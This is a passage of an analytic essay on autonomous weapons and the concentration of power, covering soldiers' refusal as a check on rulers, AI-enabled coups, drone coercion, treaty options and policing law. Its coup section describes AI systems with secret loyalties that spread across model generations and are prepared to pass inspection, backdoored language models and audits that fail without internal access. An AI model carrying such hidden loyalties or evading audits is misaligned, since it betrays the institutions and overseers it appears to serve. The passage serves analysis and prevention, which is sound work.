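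The finding about shirking is directly relevant to replacing soldiers with machines. A soldier who dislikes an order can arrive late, aim high or report that the street was blocked, and his superiors may never be sure what happened. A machine that works properly does none of this, and its logs record who gave it each instruction. Automation would therefore most easily remove the quiet forms of disobedience, which are among those that nonviolent protest encourages.

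### Leipzig and Beijing in 1989

None of these studies measures whether rulers hold back because they expect soldiers to refuse. This may have happened in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, when about 70,000 people marched through the East German city. Many marchers expected shooting, because the authorities had assembled police, soldiers and workers' militia, and East Germany's leaders had endorsed China's crackdown earlier that year. Some militiamen had refused to turn out. Local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm, and the security forces let the march pass.

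Doubts about the militia may have influenced the officials, but so may the size of the crowd, the lack of clear orders from Berlin and the fact that Soviet troops were staying in their barracks. Leipzig fits the idea that rulers fear their forces will refuse orders, but it cannot show how much that fear mattered.

In 1989 a senior Chinese general refused to send his troops to Beijing, but the operation went ahead. Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, one of China's most prestigious formations. On 18 May his superiors ordered him to send 15,000 troops with armoured vehicles to the city within two days. Xu objected that the protests called for a political solution and that good and bad people were mixed together in the crowds, whereas in combat the lines were clear. He told his superiors that they had appointed him and could also dismiss him. Firstpost's *Trial video of Chinese general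 who refused to kill youths* reported that a six-hour video of his 1990 trial had leaked, and a transcript appeared in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025).

However, Xu telephoned the army's political commissar, passed on the order and said that he could not command the operation himself. At the trial he said that the unit should carry out the order, and that only he personally was unwilling to take part. He had a reason to play down his resistance because he was defending himself before a military court, but the prosecution agreed that he had made the call.

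The authorities sentenced Xu in secret. The army entered Beijing about two weeks after martial law was declared and opened fire on civilians on 3 and 4 June, according to *Rare Video Emerges of Chinese General’s Secret Trial for Defying Tiananmen Orders* by NTD, an outlet critical of the Chinese government.

Xu's case shows how a hierarchy can work around a single refusal. A government can replace a general, and can send another regiment if the first hesitates. Refusal stops an operation only when enough people refuse at the same time, or when leaders believe they will. Leaders with an automated force could overcome refusals more easily, because they would have fewer people to replace.

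### Rulers who already have loyal troops

One objection is that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons would change little, because dictators have long found people willing to shoot for them. They recruit guards from their own family, region or sect, hire foreigners, and involve officers in crimes that a new government would punish. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, many Syrian soldiers deserted, but the government kept enough loyal units to fight a long civil war.

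Refusal is an unreliable check, as this objection holds, but loyal troops are limited in number and expensive to keep. A ruler who trusts only his own sect can recruit only from that sect, and he may have to accept less capable officers. Rulers would not bother with coup-proofing if they took obedience for granted. Machines would let a small loyal group control a much larger population, so they would probably make the most difference to rulers who have some loyal troops but too few.

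But soldiers' refusal to obey does not necessarily lead to freedom. Security forces also splintered in Libya and Yemen after 2011, and civil war followed in both countries. The argument about autonomous weapons depends only on the narrower claim that a ruler who might lose his soldiers has to take other people's wishes into account.

### The AI-enabled coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the most detailed account of how machines could replace soldiers in a seizure of power. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots that fully replace human soldiers. AI was far less capable when they wrote in April 2025, but they thought it plausible that it would surpass human experts within five or ten years. The drones in Ukraine are a long way from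 robots that could occupy a capital, but hacking does not depend on new kinds of robots.

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways of using military AI to seize power. Three of them require armed forces that already use autonomous systems widely.

In the first, the systems have a flawed command structure. The armed forces buy machines with a singular loyalty, meaning they are openly designed to obey one person or a small group above the law and the institution they serve. Nobody needs to be planning a coup when the machines are bought. A head of state can argue that they should follow his orders because he is commander-in-chief. In one of the report's scenarios, engineers train military robots during an international crisis to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority if they conflict. The robots then carry out some of his illegal orders.

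Military AI already tends to follow instructions and leave legal judgements to human operators, according to Davidson and colleagues. The demand for human control over weapons rests on the same principle. A machine that could refuse an illegal order would need some authority to judge the law, which many officers would be reluctant to give it. It would also have less information about its situation than a soldier does, so a ruler might deceive it with false reports or find a legal loophole that a human officer would not take seriously.

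Testing AI systems could also help someone plan a coup. Today a plotter has to find out which soldiers would join, and every conversation risks exposing the plot. Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup would be much less risky for someone who could reliably assess which AI systems would support it. A ruler with a copy of the software could perhaps run it through a simulated coup many times without telling any officers.

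This route probably needs the least advanced AI of the four. A fairly simple armed machine that accepts any properly authenticated order would obey whoever held the codes, provided it could do the task.

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is covertly disposed to serve someone other than the person or institution it appears to obey. Military machines might appear to obey the army but serve the head of the company that developed their AI. Davidson and colleagues think company leaders are the most likely culprits, because they control how the systems are made. They worry most that the loyalty could spread. If a company's AI does most of the company's research, a chief executive could order it to build secret loyalty into the next generation, which would then do the same for later generations, including the ones that armies buy. An inspection at purchase might come too late, because the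 AI that designed the system could have prepared it to pass.

Research so far supports only parts of this story. In work published in 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave badly when given a particular cue, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. Davidson and colleagues think such a trigger falls well short of a secret loyalty, since a secretly loyal AI would have to serve its owner flexibly in situations nobody had planned for. They judged in April 2025 that researchers could still train AI to deceive only in basic ways that were easy to discover.

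Whether auditors can find a hidden aim in an AI system seems to depend heavily on their access to it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues reported training a language model with a hidden objective and challenging four teams to find it. Three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed. An army that buys sealed software would have roughly the same access as the team that failed. These experiments used language models that researchers had altered on purpose, so they do not show how well an audit would work on a weapon, or against a developer much better at hiding aims than the auditors were at finding them.

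The third route is hacking, in which someone with no authority over the machines breaks into them, disables some and uses the rest. Davidson and colleagues argue that an attacker could take over a large part of an army this way, even though different systems have different weaknesses, because AI from a single developer might design most of the systems in a hurry and reuse the same software. A few flaws could then expose the majority. The attacker would also need much better hacking tools than the defenders have. In their scenario, a president keeps the most advanced hacking AI for himself and a few officials, and uses it against his own country's forces when the legislature opposes him.

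The remaining route is a rapid, secret build-up of force, which could happen even if the army had no autonomous weapons. Building a private army today takes many people and a long time, so someone would notice. If AI could design weapons and robots could manufacture them, far fewer people would have to know. A head of state might use loosely supervised procurement to equip a personal guard. A company with many factories and robots might switch to weapons production when the government tried to break it up. This route requires more technological progress than the others, since it needs automated factories as well as automated soldiers. It would also need materials, electricity and land, all of which are hard to hide.

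The routes can overlap. Plotters with access to the best hacking and research tools could more easily plant secret loyalties, and systems that openly obey a company's chief could plant them too. The ruler himself may be the target. A dictator who replaced his guards with machines to escape the guardianship dilemma would have to trust the people who wrote and maintained the software, and he would probably find their work harder to judge than the mood of his officers.

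### How few soldiers a coup needs

A coup plotter would not have to automate or capture a whole army. Davidson and colleagues cite three coups from a book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin: 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The Gabonese coup took place in February 1964, not in 1963 as they write, and French troops restored M'Ba within days, so it shows that 150 soldiers could capture a president but not that they could keep power.

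These coups needed so few soldiers because thousands of others did nothing. Officers may stay out because they fear bloodshed, sympathise with the plotters or do not know what is happening until it is over. A small autonomous force could take advantage of the same inaction, so even a partly automated army might be dangerous. But if the rest of the army intervened, 60 machines would be as badly outnumbered as 60 paratroopers.

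Coups are much easier in some countries than in others. According to Davidson and colleagues, plotters carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, very few of them in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. A plotter there cannot count on the army to stand aside. Reliable machines would matter more there because they would give the plotter obedient forces, which he now almost entirely lacks.

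### The people machines still need

Autonomous weapons need technicians, programmers and suppliers, any of whom could refuse to work. A programmer may have more leverage than a soldier, because one person with access to the control software could disable thousands of machines.

How much technicians can protect people by refusing to work depends on how long the ruler needs the machines to run. A coup may be over in two days, and if technicians have already charged and armed the machines, it is too late for them to refuse the next morning. Holding a country for years takes repairs, spare parts and software updates, which gives technicians time to organise but also gives the ruler time to replace them.

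A soldier facing a crowd knows what he is being asked to do and to whom, but a technician who replaces batteries at a depot may not know where the machines are going and can tell himself that the work is routine. Many people in jobs like this have kept repressive governments running without having to decide whether to shoot. Maintenance workers are therefore likely to be a weaker check than soldiers, unless they know how the government is using the machines.

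Davidson and colleagues expect sufficiently advanced AI to do this work too, and eventually to replace even the people who supported the coup. If that happened, strikes would lose most of their force. Until then, automation would leave a ruler dependent on fewer, more specialised people, some of whom might work for a company or live in another country.

### Could obedient machines protect an elected government?

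Human soldiers also carry out military coups. Soldiers who can stop a president from abolishing parliament by refusing orders can also overthrow both. An elected government with machines that no general could turn against it might be safer than one that depends on its officers' restraint. This is a serious argument for automation in countries with a history of coups.

The benefit depends on whom the machines obey. If they follow the president's orders and ignore the generals', they would protect him against a military coup, but he could also use them to stay in office after losing an election. Machines that obey the general staff would deny him that option but would not protect him against a coup by the generals. Dividing authority over the machines between the president, parliament and the courts would make either kind of coup harder, but it could also paralyse the force if those institutions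 disagreed during an invasion.

Engineers could try to make the machines obey whichever government is lawful. This works well in clear cases, such as when a colonel with no authority orders them to seize the television station. It is harder in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a parliament each claim that the other has broken the law. Human soldiers face the same difficulty and sometimes judge wrongly, but thousands of them judge separately. Identical machines would probably all respond the same way, so one design flaw, or one false report that they accepted, could commit the whole force to the wrong side. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose, among other safeguards, that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

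## Power between states and in the hands of small groups

Autonomous weapons that free a ruler from relying on his own soldiers would also change what governments can do to each other and what small groups can do to governments. Some people who worry about this expect the weapons to concentrate power in the states and firms with the best AI, chips and factories. Others expect cheap drones to spread power to weak states, rebels and criminals. Which view is right affects what a treaty should do.

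### Cheaper wars and more credible threats

Governments sometimes threaten wars they do not intend to fight, so the target of a threat has to guess whether it is serious. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, analyse how autonomous weapons would affect that guess. In the bargaining theory they use, a state is willing to fight if

p × v − c > 0

where p is its chance of winning, v is the value it places on whatever is in dispute, and c is what the war would cost it.

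Suppose a large state wants a neighbour's fishing grounds, which it values at 10, and has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war over them. If the war would bring it losses of 12, mostly soldiers' lives and voters' support, it would expect to end up 3 worse off, and the neighbour can ignore its threats. If autonomous weapons cut those losses to 2, the large state would expect to end up 7 better off. It may never have to attack, because the neighbour can make the same calculation and give way.

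States have traditionally shown that they were serious by spending heavily or risking lives, such as by mobilising an army or stationing a few soldiers where an invader would have to kill them. Sterbenz and Trager argue that this sacrifice only has to be in proportion to the losses expected in a war. When the stronger side expects to lose little, moving drones to the border may be enough. They also expect strong states to press minor claims that were not previously worth fighting over.

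Making force easier to use also has a drawback for powerful states. A very powerful state risks little when it makes a demand in private, so the target learns little about how much that state cares about the issue. Sterbenz and Trager think such states would rely more on their reputation for carrying out threats. Backing down would damage that reputation, which could lead to wars that both sides would rather have avoided.

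Autonomous weapons change much less between states that can badly hurt each other. If a war between two nuclear powers would do each of them 1,000 units of harm, and only 10 of those come from sending forces abroad, avoiding most of the 10 will not affect the decision whether to fight. The argument about coercion therefore applies to targets that cannot hit back, and cheap drones might help some of those targets retaliate.

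Sterbenz and Trager derive their predictions from a model and leave testing them to later research. As one illustration, they note that no American pilot died in 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015. But people flew those drones remotely, so human losses fell because nobody was on board, not because software chose the targets. Autonomy could reduce losses further by requiring fewer operators and by letting drones work when the enemy jams their radio links.

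Researchers disagree about whether cheap drones persuade adversaries. A survey of 259 foreign military officers in Amy Zegart's *Cheap fights, credible threats* suggests that costly signals are less credible than theorists assumed and that drones can show resolve in other ways. The survey measures what officers think, though, and governments may behave differently. Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto instead think drones make it harder to signal both clear threats and assurances of restraint, according to the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021). The assurances matter because a target has no reason to give in if the strikes will continue anyway, and an attacker who can keep striking cheaply may struggle to convince the target that the strikes will stop.

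In the position paper *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) start from domestic politics and, like Severini, expect governments to go to war more readily when few of their own soldiers die. The paper draws on announced military programmes and earlier scholarship and presents no new data. They deliberately assume that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and do not increase civilian casualties. Even then, the harm from more frequent wars could outweigh the lives saved in each one. They also warn that weak states unable to kill an invader's soldiers may turn to terrorism and assassination.

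Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that this danger comes from the absence of soldiers on the battlefield, however strictly people control the weapons. Meaningful human control would therefore not remove it.

### Factories, chips and satellite links

States with more factories can build more drones. Zachary Kallenborn notes in *Swarming Drones* that sustaining swarms, groups of drones that work together, requires a strong industrial base. Firms may gain power as well. According to Severini, SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled during the recent Iran war over the subscription used to control unmanned munitions, and the cost of each drone doubled. A former drone operator told Business Insider that Ukraine's Hornet strike drone also communicates through SpaceX's Starlink network, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. A company that runs such a network has leverage over both rich and poor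 armies.

Chips are a weaker source of concentration, at least for the drones themselves. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite the V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in swarms. Its onboard computer performs 100 trillion operations a second, while the American export controls of 2023 applied to chips that perform at least 4,800 trillion. Controls aimed at large AI data centres would miss the chips that drones need. The cheap Nvidia computers that investigators found in the drones at Zaporizhzhia fit this argument. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to spread widely, and think military data for training the software will be a more serious constraint than hardware.

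### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

The best-known argument that autonomous weapons favour small groups comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Robots in war* (2016), he pointed out that a million Kalashnikovs can kill an enormous number of people only if a million soldiers carry them, with almost a whole state to support those soldiers. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to acquire and program them.

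Remotely piloted drones still need people to fly them. If each attack takes a pilot ten minutes, a million attacks take about 167,000 hours, or 17 days for 1,000 pilots flying ten hours a day. Drones that find their own targets can all attack at once.

In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), Russell describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish that carries three grams of explosive and kills at close range. He speculates that a shipping container could hold a million of them. Synced (2017) quoted him as estimating that such drones would cost $20 to $50 each. At that price, a million would cost $20 million to $50 million, less than one modern fighter aircraft, and would need three tonnes of explosive.

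A million weapons would fit in one shipping container only if they were very small. A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, which leaves 67 cubic centimetres for each weapon, roughly a cube with 4-centimetre sides. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022) put the size needed for full autonomy at about 50 centimetres, though it suggested that special-purpose chips could reduce this to a few centimetres. If each 50-centimetre drone came in a box measuring 50 by 50 by 15 centimetres, a container would hold about 1,800, and a million would fill about 560 containers.

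The number of deaths depends on what fraction of the drones fails at each stage of the attack. These fractions are invented, and each applies to the drones left after the previous stage.

| Share of drones that... | Surprised, undefended city | Warned, defended city |
|---|---|---|
| start and fly properly | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| have the range to reach the target area | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| get past jamming, nets and guns | 1 | 0.3 |
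| find an exposed person whom no other drone has attacked | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| kill that person | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Deaths from a million drones | about 410,000 | 6,000 |

Even the lower figure is about twice the number of people al-Qaeda killed on 11 September 2001. But it is so far below a million that assuming one drone per death is a poor basis for planning. A rough check comes from StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026), which claims that Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 Russian targets in June 2026 and killed or wounded nearly 30,000 troops. That is about one casualty for every seven hits, not counting drones that missed. The figures are uncertain, many of the targets were presumably vehicles and equipment, and soldiers in trenches are harder to hit than people in a street.

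A few people would also struggle to prepare a million drones for an attack. If one person can charge, arm and set out 200 drones a day, that person would need 5,000 working days to prepare a million, and a team of 100 would need 50. A militia could find 100 people, but it would have to hide them, the drones and the explosive for weeks. Small drones also have small batteries, which limit their range, so the team would have to bring them close to the target.

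*Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell helped to make, shows terrorists using tiny drones for mass killings. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who writes on military technology, dismissed this scenario in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he disputed: that governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. The war in Ukraine has since weakened his first objection by showing that states will make small armed drones in huge numbers, although these are bigger than the ones in the film and most are remotely piloted. His other three objections have held up better.

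Defences may be less reliable than Scharre implied. One of the main defences in use today is jamming a drone's link to its operator, which would not stop a drone that has no operator. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher whose company develops cheap autonomous drones, calls defence a hard research problem that governments should start working on now. Kallenborn, however, considers swarms vulnerable to countermeasures against their information systems. Drones that share information can avoid attacking the same person, but a defender may be able to disrupt the signals they exchange.

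Kallenborn nevertheless wants governments to classify armed swarms that move and choose targets by themselves as weapons of mass destruction. He argues in a Modern War Institute article that these swarms can exceed any threshold for mass casualties. In a longer study, he adds that they would probably make a poor strategic deterrent. One reason could be that people can shelter from small drones and engineers may find a countermeasure, whereas a nuclear warhead that gets through destroys the city.

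The argument is strongest for an attacker with factories, time to prepare and no need to hide from the local police, which fits a government better than a terrorist cell. Small groups would more likely get such swarms by stealing them, buying them or receiving them from a state, as they now get missiles.

### What recent wars suggest

Ukraine is the best evidence that drones help a weaker state. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, says drones account for more than 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). In June 2025 Ukraine used trucks to smuggle drones close to Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. It said some drones used AI to continue along a planned route after losing their signal. Russia's larger air force did not protect it from this attack.

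In the bargaining model's fishing example, the large state had cut its cost of war to 2. If its neighbour acquires drones that can do 8 worth of damage to ports and refineries, that cost rises to 10. The expected gain is still 9, so war is no longer worthwhile. Autonomous weapons make it easier to coerce a defenceless neighbour, but cheap drones can give that neighbour a way to retaliate. Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* reports that Zegart similarly expects countermeasures to follow as states use drones more.

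Two attacks on Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq oil plant suggest that smaller forces can now do more damage. In 2006 al-Qaeda sent men and car bombs, but guards killed the attackers before they could damage the plant. In 2019 drones and missiles badly damaged it, and Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility. However, *Assess Autonomous Weapons* (2024) notes that Iranian forces reportedly facilitated the 2019 attack and may have launched it. Some of the power that rebels appear to have gained may therefore belong to a state.

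Richer states have benefited from drones as well. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy much of the Armenian side's armour and air defences. The evidence on militants is also less alarming than the Saudi case suggests. Doctor and Walsh (2021), in *The Coercive Logic of Militant Drone Use*, conclude that drones strengthen militant groups but do not transform insurgency or regularly allow the groups to coerce governments. Islamic State used drones to coordinate its attacks in Mosul in 2016 but lost the city the following year.

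Nearly all of this evidence concerns drones that people piloted or sent to fixed coordinates. Russell cites a UN report that Turkish Kargu-2 drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. He takes this to mean that they attacked autonomously, but "remotely" could mean that an operator controlled them. In Ukraine, an expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term, partly because a drone that makes an error on a 200-kilometre flight might attack friendly forces or civilians.

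So far, piloted drones seem to have spread the ability to resist and do damage more than they have concentrated power. They have done less to spread the ability to rule, since holding territory still takes soldiers, officials and money. It is unclear whether autonomous weapons will spread power or concentrate it. If one person could run many drones, that would help a small army that is short of pilots, as the report by UNIAN suggests. It would also help a state with large factories, which could use more of the drones it makes without training a pilot for every one in the air.

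### What each claim implies for a treaty

If the main danger is the spread of autonomous weapons, the obvious remedy is to stop them from reaching new owners. The World Economic Forum article calls for states to agree on measures to keep them from non-state groups, and Kallenborn recommends new non-proliferation treaties for swarms.

The model for such treaties is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It allows the five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 to keep their weapons, but they must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members accept inspections and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty has helped limit the spread of these weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and only nine do today. But more than half a century later the original five still have their arsenals, and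 the treaty has done little to reduce their power over other states.

A treaty that copied this structure for autonomous weapons would probably be just as unequal and less effective. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and inspectors can account for. Autonomous weapons need modest chips and software that anyone can copy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a survey that found at least 24 models of loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, in 16 countries. Not all of these choose their own targets, but the group of permitted owners would already be large, and the states outside it would know that rivals could acquire the weapons in secret. The drones in Libya arrived despite a complete UN arms embargo.

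A narrower rule could apply only to militias and criminal groups. Governments would find this easier to accept because none of them would lose anything, including power over their neighbours.

If concentration is the main danger, a treaty has to bind the states that are ahead. It could hold every state's autonomous forces to the same maximum size or ban some weapons for everyone. The strongest states would give up the most, so they have the most reason to refuse, and they would want to verify that rivals complied. Russell found in 2015 that his warning about mass destruction pleased the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but not the Americans and British, who he suspects wanted to preserve their military superiority.

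A strong state may still accept a ban that applies equally to all states if the weapons would mainly help others. Russell's example is biological weapons, which the United States renounced in 1969 after President Nixon became convinced that cheap weapons of mass killing would reduce American security. The risk of weapons spreading is therefore the better argument for persuading great powers, but it favours bans on the cheap weapons that threaten them over limits on the expensive ones they already have.

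Russell discusses a compromise that supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons considered at a meeting in 2019. It would set a minimum weight and explosive payload, which would rule out small anti-personnel drones. An 1868 declaration against exploding projectiles under 400 grams provided a precedent. The rule would apply to every state, but it would favor the major powers, which could keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft that poorer states cannot afford. Russell thinks the rule would be better than nothing, but he expects manufacturers to press against the size limit and a black market to emerge.

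Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a rule that deals more directly with coercion. They would require a meaningful human presence on the battlefield wherever a state uses autonomous weapons, so that its government still risks its own soldiers' lives. A treaty with this rule would once again help deter attacks on weak neighbours. Unless it made an exception for forces defending their own territory, it would be hardest on a country like Ukraine, which turned to robots because it had too few soldiers.

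### Should democracies stay ahead?

Some people reject limits because they want democracies to keep a lead. They argue that if authoritarian governments will build autonomous forces regardless of any treaty, democracies that hold back would let the least accountable rulers coerce everyone else. Even Simmons-Edler and colleagues concede that if an aggressive power refused limits and developed weapons that nothing else could counter, other states might have to build fully autonomous weapons as a deterrent.

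The main reply is that someone could capture the world's strongest autonomous force, so a force built by a democracy may not stay under democratic control. An elected president, a general or the head of a supplier might turn it to private use by the routes that Davidson and colleagues describe. Outsiders might also capture it, and Russell warns that software updates or a cyberattack could change the balance between robot-armed states overnight. A larger lead makes capture more tempting and its consequences worse, since fewer foreign governments could resist whoever ended up in command.

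Ukraine's experience is a strong argument against democracies disarming, and the reply does not show that they should. But deterring an attack takes less force than dominating every rival. In the bargaining model, a defender only has to make the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain, which does not require the ability to win a war of conquest. A democracy could aim for that smaller force and accept the same limits as its rivals on anything larger, provided it could tell whether they were complying.

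## Use against a state's own population

Anyone who took control of a state's autonomous weapons would probably use them first at home, against protesters, judges or rival politicians. The laws of war would rarely apply, because they govern armed conflict, and a government can use a great deal of violence against its own people without it counting as armed conflict.

### The threshold of armed conflict

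Almost any use of armed force between two states starts an armed conflict, but the threshold within a state is much higher. Most lawyers use the test that the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal set out in 1995 in the case of Duško Tadić, which requires "protracted armed violence" between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. Judges later split this into two requirements. The violence must be intense, which they assess from how long the fighting lasts, what weapons the sides use and how many people die or flee. The government's opponents must be organised, with commanders, a supply of weapons and the ability to plan operations.

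If police kill 500 unarmed demonstrators in an afternoon, the killings may be murder, and perhaps a crime against humanity, but they are not an armed conflict because no organised force is fighting back, so the laws of war do not apply. The more completely a ruler dominates his opponents, the less likely they are to form an armed group, and the less likely the laws of war are to restrain him. Autonomous weapons that broke up every protest before it could grow into a rebellion might keep a country below the threshold of armed conflict indefinitely. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* concludes that the laws of war are never the only legal framework for autonomous weapons, and in many cases not the main one.

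### Article 1 of the CCW

Most of the CCW originally applied only to international conflicts. In December 2001 its parties considered an American proposal to extend Article 1 to civil wars. *Second Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Maresca, 2002) reports that nobody opposed the change.

The amended article does not cover policing. Paragraph 2 excludes isolated and sporadic acts of violence and "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". Paragraph 4 bars anyone from invoking the convention to affect a government's responsibility to maintain law and order "by all legitimate means".

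Under paragraph 7, any protocol the parties adopt after 1 January 2002 may "apply, exclude or modify" the scope that paragraphs 2 to 6 set. The exclusion of riots is in paragraph 2, so on its plain wording the article lets a new protocol on autonomous weapons set a different scope and cover policing.

The negotiators of paragraph 7 may have had something narrower in mind. Maresca, a legal adviser at the ICRC, explained that states would decide case by case which kinds of armed conflict each new protocol covered, and he did not mention policing. According to the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, Mexico declared in 2003 that it understood the paragraph to mean future protocols could still apply to civil wars. Mexico seems to have worried that a later protocol might cover less than the amended article.

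The amended protocol on mines is a precedent for reaching further than the convention, since it already applied to civil wars before 2001, although it too excluded riots. The parties could therefore probably include policing in a protocol despite Article 1 if they all agreed, but any one of them can block this. Anews reports that the GGE's mandate for 2027 and 2028 is to develop an instrument on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures.

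### The law on force in policing

Human rights law applies in peace as well as in war. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), its main treaty on these questions, forbids arbitrary killing, and governments may not suspend that rule even in an emergency. Two sets of UN standards, from 1979 and 1990, add more detailed rules for police. As Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) explains, police may use force only if it is necessary and proportionate, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life.

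Necessity and proportionality have different meanings in the laws of war, and the police versions are much stricter.

| | Laws of war | Human rights law in policing |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the state may intentionally kill | Enemy fighters, including those who pose no threat at that moment, unless they have surrendered or are out of action | Only someone whose death is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life |
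| Capture | Usually optional | The normal course, followed by a trial |
| Proportionality | Expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage | The harm done must not exceed the interest protected |
| Bystanders | Some unintended deaths may be lawful | No concept of acceptable collateral damage |

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions until 2016, illustrated the difference with the example of a fleeing thief. Police may not kill a thief who poses no immediate danger, even if he will otherwise escape. In a 2014 talk reprinted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Heyns also pointed out that self-defence does not apply to machines. An officer under attack may shoot to save her own life, but a drone has no life to save, so it may not kill people for throwing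 stones at it.

The covenant also protects peaceful assembly. Police may disperse an assembly only in exceptional cases, and may never use firearms to disperse a non-violent gathering. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the covenant, concluded in 2020 that fully autonomous weapons capable of lethal force against participants "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". The year before, it had advised states not to develop or operate autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement, in war or peace, unless their use was shown to respect the right to life.

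These opinions are influential but, unlike the covenant, do not bind governments. The freedom of assembly is also less protected than the right to life, because a government may suspend it in a declared emergency as far as the situation strictly requires. This gives a ruler who fears mass protests a reason to declare an emergency.

Victims have a right to a remedy, so the state must investigate, prosecute serious violations and provide reparations. Human Rights Watch expects autonomous weapons to create a gap in accountability. A commander is normally liable for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known about it, and he may be unable to foresee what a machine will do. But Human Rights Watch accepts that operators who use such a weapon with clear intent to kill unlawfully could probably be held criminally liable. The same would apply to a president who deliberately sends armed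 drones against a crowd.

### Harm to victims and the power of rulers

Heyns raised domestic use early, warning in his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council that states could use autonomous weapons to suppress domestic enemies, terrorise the population and break up demonstrations. He also repeated a remark that robots "do not question their commanders or stage coups", which summarises the argument about rulers and soldiers, but he did not develop it. The next paragraph returns to the risk of arbitrary killing, and Heyns asks governments for a moratorium in the report.

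States first discussed these weapons in an international forum on 30 May 2013, when the council debated the report, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013). The discussions moved from this human rights body to the CCW the following year, and the laws of war became the main subject.

Heyns kept raising police use of these weapons at the CCW. He told its 2014 meeting that manufacturers were marketing machines to disperse demonstrators with tear gas or rubber bullets, shock them from the air, or mark supposed troublemakers with paint. One product, the "Riobot", was advertised for use against strikes at African mines, though it did not yet release force autonomously. He avoided the word "lethal" because force used by police is not normally meant to kill. In 2016, he and Maina Kiai, the rapporteur on freedom of assembly, argued that officers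 at an assembly must stay "personally in control" of any release of force. By then he wanted autonomous weapons without meaningful human control banned in both war and policing. In a report to the General Assembly that year, he also warned of a "protection gap" if the Human Rights Council did not deal with these weapons in domestic policing, since other UN bodies do not play the same role there.

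In a 2016 speech to the CCW's parties, he said that if machines used force without human control, leaders might find it easier to order force and then blame the machine when things went wrong. He was concerned that nobody would answer for the deaths. He did not say that such leaders would need fewer people to obey them.

*A Hazard to Human Rights* covers six rights and principles: life, peaceful assembly, dignity, non-discrimination, privacy and remedy. It discusses the survival of rulers only briefly, in a passage on how fear deters protest. That passage quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the threat of automated violence could "keep tyrants in power" with little or no actual violence. Like Heyns, Human Rights Watch recognises that these weapons could entrench a ruler, but both write mostly about the people the weapons would kill, injure, watch or intimidate.

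The difference matters because many of Human Rights Watch's objections depend on machines judging badly. It doubts that they could read a person's intentions, calm a confrontation or tell violent protesters from peaceful ones. It thinks software is unlikely ever to match people at this, and would object on grounds of dignity even if software did. Still, technical progress would weaken this part of its case. It would probably strengthen Asaro's, because people have more reason to fear a drone that reliably finds the organisers of a march than one that often makes mistakes.

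Of the six, the right of assembly is most closely connected to power concentration. It protects people's ability to confront a government in large numbers, and soldiers have sometimes refused orders during such confrontations. A ban based on that right would do more to preserve a check on rulers than one based only on the accuracy of machines.

### Weapons that police may use and armies may not

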